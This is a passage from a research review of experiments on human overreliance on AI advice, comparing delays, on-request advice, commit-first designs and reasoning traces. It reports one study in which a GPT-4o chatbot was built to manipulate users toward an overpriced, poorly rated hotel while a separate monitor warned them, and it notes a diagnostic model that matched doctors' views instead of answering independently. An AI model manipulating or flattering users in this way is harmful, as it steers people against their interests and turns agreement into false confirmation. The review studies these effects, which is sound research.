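In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing the full trace rather than the answer alone raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The trace's discrimination score was as good as that of the two-sided arguments, and the summary also did better than no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM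 Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem in another experiment, where explanations written by language models increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were shown two-sided arguments. This may be because the case against an answer gives the reader something specific to check. For example, one problem asked for the value of an integral, and the AI correctly gave π²/4 − 2. The case against it was that a sign error in one step would produce π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader who knows some calculus can check that sign without solving the whole problem. Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer, and an objection of this kind helps them do that more than another paragraph supporting the answer would.

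The evidence is weak, however. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is a difference of about seven judgments and could easily be chance. The objections may also have made people warier in general, since the model wrote a case against every answer, including the right ones. Compared with the one-sided argument, adding the case against reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3 points. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so the net effect was a small gain. With an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the same changes would reduce the share of correct decisions by about 5 points.

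It is unclear how readers who couldn't solve the problems got anything useful from the trace, but they may have judged its quality. Participants said that 43.5 percent of the traces did not help them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they accepted only 35.6 percent of the answers that came with these traces. The figures imply that about 56 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 45 percent of the answers whose traces they found helpful. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but participants relied too heavily on helpful ones. They accepted 86.7 percent of the answers that came with helpful traces and judged only 55.8 percent of them correctly.

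Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate when they saw no reasoning trace. They judged 80.0 percent of answers correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and 63.6 percent when they also saw the full trace. These groups were small, but the result suggests that making knowledgeable people read the AI's reasoning could do more harm than letting them compare their own answer with the AI's.

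### What forced reading could catch

Forced reading is most likely to expose errors visible on the page, such as contradictions, wrong calculations, and invented details that the reader can check against the original material. Readers will probably still miss many omitted steps, and forced reading gives little protection against unfaithful traces. A reasoning summary can also turn a visible contradiction into an omission by dropping one of the conflicting steps.

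False alarms could outnumber the errors caught. Suppose people must read the reasoning behind 1,000 answers, and 50 of those answers have flawed reasoning. At the average rates that Park and colleagues found, readers would report an error in about 35 of the 50 if the flaws were all contradictions, or 20 if they were all omissions. They would also report errors in about 147 of the 950 sound cases. At the rates for verdicts that matched the consensus, false alarms would fall to 38, but readers would catch only about 28 contradictions or 16 omissions.

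The harm from these false alarms depends on what people do next. They lose only a little time if they recheck the step and then accept the answer, but if they reject it, they may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Neither Park and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues measured what people did after a false alarm.

A more specific question might help readers notice omissions. Park and colleagues tested this with an AI judge instead of human readers. When they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judge caught 31 percent of omissions. Giving it definitions of the three error types raised this to 79 percent, while false alarms on clean reasoning stayed at 20 percent. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90 percent, but false alarms rose to 50 percent. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that a forcing question should describe the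 kinds of error to look for without implying that a particular one is there.

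## Experiments that delay the AI's advice or show it only on request

Delaying an AI's advice or showing it only on request gives people time to think first, but it doesn't show them where to look for a mistake. The main evidence that this can be enough to reduce overreliance comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which a simulated AI gave advice about food. Some later papers describe this experiment inaccurately. The few tests with language models are less encouraging, and one of them could not measure overreliance.

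### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten items, so a random guess would get the ingredient right 10 percent of the time and both choices right 1 percent of the time. The researchers excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199 participants.

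Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on 3 of the other 12. In those cases, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. For example, given a plate of rice, chicken and peas, it might list only the chicken and peas and recommend replacing the peas. Participants could catch the mistake by looking at the photograph, which would still show the rice.

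The experiment compared six interfaces:

- **No AI.** Participants saw the photograph and the two menus.
- **Explanation.** The AI's advice appeared at once. It listed the ingredients the AI had recognized and its four best replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor.
- **Explanation with confidence.** This was the same, except that the AI also gave a confidence percentage when it was unsure.
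- **Wait.** The message "AI is processing the image" appeared for 30 seconds before the advice.
- **On request.** The advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Decide first, then update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The last three are the forcing designs. The researchers expected people to form a guess during the wait and then check whether the explanation supported it. They chose the button partly because earlier research had found that people can resist advice they didn't ask for. They thought people using the third design would be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.

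None of the three asked participants to think of reasons why the AI might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment that way. A designer who relied on that description might add such a prompt and wrongly cite Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 results as evidence for it.

### Fewer wrong acceptances, but no gain in accuracy

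The published results combine the two explanation interfaces into one group and the three forcing designs into another. The fourth row below is not in the paper, but it follows from the other averages because the AI was right on 9 of every 12 questions.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
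| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with ordinary explanations, and their overreliance was 16 percentage points lower (p = 0.003). They still did worse than people with no AI, who got 49 percent of the same questions right. Wrong advice with ordinary explanations lowered accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss.

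Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. Both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

By the implied figures, forcing raised correct choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by about 5 points when it was right. Because the AI was right 75 percent of the time, the net gain was only about one point, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. If the same changes occurred with other AIs, forcing would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 79 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These estimates are rough because the standard errors on the overall averages are about 2 points. The 5-point loss could really be zero or twice as large.

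Another drawback of the wait is the extra time. If a 30-second delay produced the one-point gain, people would spend 50 more minutes on 100 decisions and choose one more correct ingredient.

Forcing seems to have made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, as well as more suspicious. On the implied figures, discrimination rose from 8 points to 19, and d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49. Discrimination was still poor, however, and some of the people who chose the right ingredient would have done so without any advice.

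The results are weaker for the complete answer, which includes the replacement. Overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, which was not statistically significant. Correct answers rose by 6 points when the AI was wrong and fell by an implied 5 points when it was right, well short of the break-even ratio. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance in choosing the ingredient to remove, but not clearly in the whole task.

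Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but this doesn't show that the designs work equally well. The analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions across five interfaces, or about 44 participants and 130 decisions per interface, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether hasty thinking or anchoring causes more overreliance.

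### Participants did not clearly dislike forcing

The average ratings offer little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* repeats this claim. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

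| Statement | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust this AI's suggestions | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Complexity was the only rating that differed significantly between forcing and ordinary explanations. Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with forcing, but these differences could be due to chance, and difficulty ratings were almost identical. Participants preferred either kind of AI help to none. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in effectiveness or ratings, so the experiment can't show that the most effective design was the least liked.

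The claim that an interface has to be unpleasant to work comes from correlations. Participants who trusted the system less, or were less keen to use it, did better when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder were also better at choosing the right ingredient in those cases. These correlations don't show that the claim is true, because a skeptical person might give low ratings and catch more errors with any interface, and someone who catches the AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

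### Need for cognition made less difference than the paper suggests

To see who benefited, the researchers divided participants at the median score on the questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking.

| | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
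| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use frequently (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is mixed. Both groups improved significantly, by 21 and 17 points, at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only the group that enjoys thinking improved significantly on the complete answer. Overreliance also fell significantly in that group, by 20 points, while the 13-point fall in the other group was not significant. The researchers analyzed each group separately and did not report a test of whether the two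 groups' changes differed. A result can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the true effects are the same.

The low group overrelied less to begin with, but not because its members were more careful. With ordinary explanations, they chose a wrong ingredient other than the one the AI suggested 38 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in the high group.

Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking, those with high need for cognition, disliked forcing. They trusted the AI significantly less, were significantly less willing to use the system often and found it significantly more complex. None of the ratings changed significantly among people with low need for cognition. A lack of need for the extra step can't explain the high group's dislike, because they accepted 77 percent of the wrong ingredients without it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with low need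 for cognition might accept stricter designs and benefit more from them, but they did not test this.

### A delay also changes what people think of the AI

Buçinca and colleagues took the idea of a delay partly from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). Park's team questioned whether software should always respond as fast as possible when it helps people make serious decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Designers had already used slowness to encourage reflection, but the team noted that it was unclear whether users gained any useful insight from the wait. Buçinca and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a delay can make users more accurate. The title describes a slightly different effect, that users become better at assessing the algorithm, which need not lead to better decisions.

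A delay can also reduce reliance without making anyone think harder. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people regard prediction as easy for an algorithm, so signs of effort don't make its predictions seem better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, summarize the same research as showing that people rate slow algorithmic predictions as less accurate and rely on them less. If that happened during the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, participants may have rejected wrong advice because the AI seemed less accurate, and they would then have rejected more right advice too. The rise in discrimination suggests that this was not the whole explanation, but the measured rise combines all three forcing designs and may not hold for the wait alone.

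Delaying a language model's answer may make users less critical of it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which a chatbot began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People found its answers least thoughtful when the wait was shortest. The researchers concluded that delay changed how users interpreted the answers, but not how much mental effort they experienced. This suggests that a wait may not make users think harder. They may instead take the pause as a sign that the model has been careful, and accept a wrong answer more readily.

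Reasoning models already make users wait, so records from public chatbots give some idea of how delays affect people outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Congestion at the companies running the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. The slower answers were not detectably more or less likely to win. The votes measure preference, not correctness, so they don't show whether visitors read the slow answers more critically.

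Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from a base of roughly 22 percent. If the pattern held, increasing a wait from 5 seconds to 30 would lower the chance by about 3 points. This matters because a follow-up question is one way to check an answer. In a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, slow replies also made people less likely to continue the conversation.

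In another result from compar:IA, the same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when visitors watched the model write it word by word, but only 29 percent when the site replayed a stored copy all at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version incorrect. An interface that hides an answer and then reveals it in one piece could therefore reduce acceptance just by changing how the text appears. To isolate the effect of forcing, researchers would have to make the ordinary interface reveal its answers the same way.

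### Pausing only when people trust the AI too much

Cognitive forcing takes time and can make people reject correct answers, so Buçinca and colleagues proposed using it only where it was likely to improve the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* by adapting the interface to how much each user trusted the AI.

Participants answered 30 school science questions with two options each. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw a simulated AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71 percent of the time, and people working alone scored 67 percent. A parallel study had doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms.

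Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had initially disagreed with it switched to its diagnosis 26 percent of the time if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. These rates cover only cases of initial disagreement, so they are not directly comparable with the overreliance figures from the meal experiment.

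Srinivasan and Thomason then added two kinds of delay to the science questions, with about 30 people in each group. When a participant's trust was above 8, the interface showed the AI's advice, asked them to consider it carefully and blocked the final choice for 10 seconds. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy at those moments. When trust was below 5, participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. This did not reduce underreliance or improve accuracy. The paper shows the size of these effects only in a chart.

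The experiment doesn't show whether a pause works better after the advice than before it, because the two delays also had different messages, occurred at different levels of trust and targeted different errors. Every participant had already answered alone, after at least 10 seconds with the question, so a further delay before the advice gave them nothing new to consider. A pause after the advice let them compare the AI's choice with their own. That pause also included an instruction to think carefully, which may explain part of its effect.

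When trust was low, the researchers showed participants a short argument for the AI's choice and made them wait 15 seconds before deciding, which reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 percent across the science and medical tasks. When trust was high, they showed reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. Doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw supporting arguments, and highly trusting participants did worse when they always saw objections to an overconfident AI than when they saw none.

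The final experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The model produced ten chains of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer. Participants with low trust saw a chain that supported this answer, while those with high trust saw one that led to the other option, if there was one. At high trust, overreliance was 42.4 percent with this treatment and 56.4 percent without it. At low trust, underreliance was 44.4 percent with it and 65.1 percent without it. Accuracy when trust was either low or high was 67.8 percent with the treatment and 58.4 percent without it. These results are encouraging for showing a model's reasoning selectively, but they don't show that a pause works with a language model, because the treatment changed what people read.

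All these comparisons have a statistical problem. The researchers compared moments when participants reported high or low trust, but the treatment itself could change how much participants trusted the AI. The people who reached those moments may therefore have differed between groups, despite random assignment.

The method would also be hard to use in ordinary products, where users don't rate their trust after every answer. The best estimate of trust from users' behavior had a correlation of only 0.51 with their ratings and was unreliable at detecting very high or low trust. The participants also learned straight away whether an answer was right, which users of chat products rarely do.

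### Delaying or hiding a language model's reasoning

*Seeing the reasoning*, the fact-checking study by Sun, Wei and colleagues, used an interface closer to an ordinary chat window. Its 68 participants each entered six factual questions and received a language model's answers with step-by-step reasoning. They were split into three groups of 22 or 23 people. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay that depended on the length of the reasoning, and the third had to click a "Show/Hide thinking steps" button to see it. After each answer, participants said whether they accepted it and rated their confidence and trust.

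| | Immediate | Delayed | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.66 | 5.60 | 5.59 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.03 |

None of the differences was significant, but the study doesn't appear to have measured overreliance, so this is probably not evidence that delay and on-demand display fail to reduce it. The researchers planted errors in the reasoning but didn't change the answers. When the question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, every participant saw the correct answer, no. The flawed reasoning included the false claim that Miami is in California, followed by the fact that the city is on the Atlantic, and ended with the same answer. The paper describes no trials with a false answer. If there were none, participants could have accepted every answer without making a mistake.

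The study can measure underreliance. People accepted 94 percent of the correct answers when the reasoning was sound and 86 percent when it was flawed, so flawed reasoning made them reject more right answers. That reaction is understandable, and it would protect them when a flawed argument leads to a false answer. But an interface that makes people open the reasoning would also expose them to poor arguments for correct answers.

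Even for underreliance, the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Delaying the reasoning could have changed acceptance by anything from a 3-point fall to a 15-point rise, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The delay was also brief. The researchers did not report how many people in the on-request group opened the reasoning. If few did, that group's results mostly reflect the effect of showing answers without reasoning.

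The button in this study also hid less than the one in the meal experiment. It hid only the steps and left the answer visible.

*Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) hid ChatGPT's decisions and explanations unless participants chose to see them. The 810 participants decided whether statements about food were facts or myths. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked them to imagine that their work would go to an organization concerned with children's health. How people used ChatGPT varied with their usual way of making decisions. A button that reveals advice may therefore affect users differently, since people who habitually hand decisions to others can press it at once. Comparing participants who asked for advice with those who didn't can't show whether hiding it helps, because participants chose which group they were in.

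### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

A larger experiment did not reproduce the benefit of forcing. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing designs with biased AI advice in mental health emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), the experiment had 373 participants, and three designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about the risk of psychiatric violence. The failure was especially clear among people with low need for cognition. That summary doesn't name the designs or give effect sizes, so it is unclear how closely the designs matched those from 2021, or whether they had a small effect or none.

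The lack of visible evidence could explain the difference. In the meal experiment, participants could see the food that the AI overlooked, but they can't see in a case description whether a person will become violent. More time doesn't help much when people have nothing to check the advice against, as with the hardest biographies in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Bias is also harder to notice than a single mistake. An algorithm might recommend calling the police more often for Black men than for white men in the same condition, while each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. A user would have to compare cases to see the pattern, but delaying the advice or showing it only on request directs attention to the case on the screen. Users who share the bias may still not see an error.

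The wording of the advice may matter more than the time people get to consider it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions. If Vejandla and colleagues used direct recommendations, the pause they tested may have had to undo an effect that different wording could have prevented.

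Need for cognition offers a partial explanation. In the meal experiment, forcing helped participants with a low need for cognition choose the right ingredient, but it did not significantly improve their complete answers. Forcing may help such people with easy checks but not with difficult judgments. There was also little earlier evidence that the 2021 result would carry over to psychiatric decisions. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that researchers had not yet explored how forcing strategies affect these decisions.

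Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no sign that requiring people to type a response to a warning made it more effective. In their experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that tried to steer them, for example toward an overpriced hotel with a lower rating. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Participants who received no help followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, while those warned at that moment followed 53.7 percent. Those who also had to type a response to the warning followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either figure. Each group had only 30 people, too few to tell whether the typing weakened the warning.

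## Experiments that ask users to decide or predict first

Commit-first designs require users to record an answer before seeing the AI's advice. This requires more of users than a 30-second wait for the advice, during which they can think about something else.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical version of the procedure, which researchers call the judge-advisor system. Participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence, then saw an AI's prediction and explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to select the features it highlighted. They then made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

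Researchers often use this procedure only to measure reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures based on it. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move toward it. If the customer with the $200 coat types $180, sees the AI's $200 and changes to $190, the weight of advice is 0.5. Both measure how much the advice changed the user's answer. To find out whether answering first helped, researchers also need a group that sees the advice straight away, which many experiments lack.

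### Less anchoring or more stubbornness

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's could lower agreement with the AI by reducing anchoring on its answer or by making users stick to their own. Either effect helps when only the user is right and does harm when only the AI is right. Researchers therefore can't tell from a fall in agreement which effect caused it.

How often people revise their answers is a better clue. If committing first only removed anchoring, people would still change their answers when the AI had a stronger case. People who almost never do are probably attached to their answers or paying little attention to the advice.

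Committing first could also improve discrimination, if a conflict between the two answers prompts users to look for the mistake.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people chose the missing panel in up to 16 visual puzzles, answering each one before they saw an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent. That confidence was often misplaced, averaging 3.66 when only 37.0 percent of first answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 49.8 percent after participants saw the AI's answer, still well below the AI's own accuracy, which the interface gave as about 76 percent. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show whether people would have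 used the AI better without that step.

### Small gains in forecasting risk

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, included a comparison group. They recruited 1,156 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The advice came from a conventional statistical model, not a language model.

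The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who predicted a 30 percent chance of default for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Commit-first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
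| Commit-first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Having users commit first gave the best scores of the five ways of presenting the algorithm, but the advantage over the ordinary display, which showed the algorithm's prediction at once, was tiny (0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations). The evidence for this advantage is also modest (p = 0.041 and 0.019), given that the researchers compared four alternatives with the ordinary display.

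Most of the improvement over people without the algorithm appeared in participants' first predictions, before they saw the advice for that case (0.022 of the 0.032 gain for defendants and 0.042 of the 0.056 gain for loans). Green and Chen suggest that seeing the algorithm's predictions for earlier cases trained people to predict better themselves. That could help a loan officer who judges similar applications every day, but it would do little for someone asking a chatbot unrelated questions.

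Participants gave percentages, so we can't count how many of the algorithm's right and wrong predictions they accepted. But committing first probably didn't make them resist the algorithm, because across the five designs, the groups that matched its predictions more often tended to score higher, and the commit-first group scored highest. Committing first also didn't teach them when to trust the algorithm. They didn't rely more on its better predictions than on its worse ones, and those who happened to see a more accurate set of predictions tended to rate the algorithm as less accurate.

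Predicting first reduced one kind of bias. When participants saw the algorithm's prediction immediately, their adjustments to it were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. When they made their own prediction first, the gap was 0.6 points.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their diagnoses

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before clicking a button to see the AI's results, and could then revise what they had recorded.

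The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle next to those scoring at least 60 percent. Findings just above and just below this cutoff have nearly the same score, so comparing them tests for anchoring. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 percent just below the cutoff to 48 percent just above it. Among those who diagnosed first, it rose from 25 to 40 percent. In a statistical model, the jump was significantly larger in the first group.

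Anchoring mostly affected less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that didn't need immediate care, radiologists who could see its output agreed with it in 76 percent of diagnoses, compared with 65 percent for those who diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent.

Fogliato and colleagues also report results separately for right and wrong AI advice, using the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree. Each diagnosis was a yes or no, so the reported accuracy determines how often participants agreed with the AI.

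| | AI shown at once | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Discrimination | 58 points | 60 points |

Diagnosing first lowered agreement with both right and wrong advice, but hardly changed how well the radiologists told the two apart. With only 19 participants, differences this small could be due to chance. If they were real, the design would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, and at that rate the same changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. Across all findings, the radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately were 91 percent accurate, and those who diagnosed first were 90 percent accurate.

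The eight radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. They revised about 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and often spent little time looking at its results. They may have changed so few because they were attached to their first diagnoses, but reopening a finished case also takes effort, and some radiologists thought the AI was often wrong.

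Seeing the AI first also seems to have made radiologists more willing to ask for help when they disagreed with it. Those who saw it first wanted a colleague's opinion on 11 percent of the findings they reported but the AI had not flagged, compared with 6 percent in the other group. They found the AI useful on 36 percent of the images, compared with 17 percent, although this difference was not significant. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not clearly slow people down.

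### Wrong advice, right advice and language models

Deciding first should help mainly when the AI is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found this pattern among trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat it when it was misleading, in both the plan and the reason. The paper suggests that their own plan may have given them something to compare with the recommendation, but it also lists commitment to the first answer as a possible cause.

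Two experiments on legal judgments provide weaker support for deciding first than they may appear to. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged cases more accurately before seeing wrong AI support than other people did after seeing it. This compares judgments made without AI to judgments made under its influence, so it shows that wrong advice reduces accuracy. It doesn't show that people who commit to a good judgment first will keep it once they see the advice.

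When the AI is usually right, consulting it before deciding may work better. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who consulted the AI first averaged 85 percent, and those who wrote their own assessment first averaged 82 percent. The difference was not significant (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and both groups did better than the 75 percent that doctors scored with ordinary references. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percent higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors had little to gain by resisting its advice.

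Unlike the radiologists, these doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's response. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. One likely reason is that the AI responded to what they had written. It listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and commented on both, whereas the radiologists had to compare a screen of flags with their own diagnoses.

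The same feature created a problem because doctors pasted their own assessment into the chat along with the case. The researchers told the model to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in the transcripts it didn't always appear to do so. If a model adjusts its answer to match the user's, the user may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described forming their own view first and then checking it with a language model. They run the same risk if they include their suspected diagnosis in the question. A commit-first interface can avoid this by generating the model's answer before giving the model the user's answer.

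### AI reasoning still sways people who have decided

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether AI reasoning would still affect people who had already decided, and whether it would make them neglect information that they had and the AI lacked.

The 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined who should be hired. Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. For each new candidate, they made an initial decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, which gave them a reason to take both seriously.

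The experiment had a 3×2 design. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one paragraph of it, and the third saw three lines of argument. In all three groups, participants judged 20 candidates without the personality ratings and then 20 with them. The AI never had these ratings, and the researchers told participants so before the second set.

In one example, the AI advised against hiring a candidate with an education rating of 1 and an experience rating of 3, noting that the company had rejected someone with equal experience and an education rating of 4. This argument is reasonable if education and experience are all you know. But in the hiring formula, two extra points for personality count as much as three for education. A participant who knew that the new candidate had a personality rating of 5 and the rejected one had a 3 would have good reason to ignore the comparison.

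| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without personality ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with personality ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from personality ratings | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used the personality ratings well. Those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often once they had the ratings (p < 0.001 for both lengths of reasoning). Their accuracy also improved less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning, 0.002 for extensive). Over 20 candidates, the smaller improvement amounts to about half a decision.

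Even that may overstate how much the reasoning reduced participants' use of their own knowledge. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of candidates, and Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first set. Higher initial accuracy, rather than worse use of the personality ratings, therefore explains part of the smaller gain.

Agreement was almost the same with one paragraph of reasoning as with three, although earlier research on persuasion had suggested that longer arguments would be more convincing. Designers therefore can't expect to solve the problem by shortening the reasoning.

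Recording an independent answer first did not stop the AI's reasoning from influencing people's final answers. It may still have reduced that influence, but the experiment can't show by how much because every participant did it. Chen, Gao and Liang argue that answering first rules out anchoring as the cause. It rules out anchoring in the first decision, but the AI's argument can still affect people when they reconsider.

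The reasoning was also more one-sided than a full reasoning trace might be. For the extensive version, the researchers told a model to give three reasons supporting the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for a short extract with a clear conclusion and told it to avoid phrases such as "difficult to decide". A full trace might contain doubts that would make readers more cautious. Both versions resemble the one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which made participants more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

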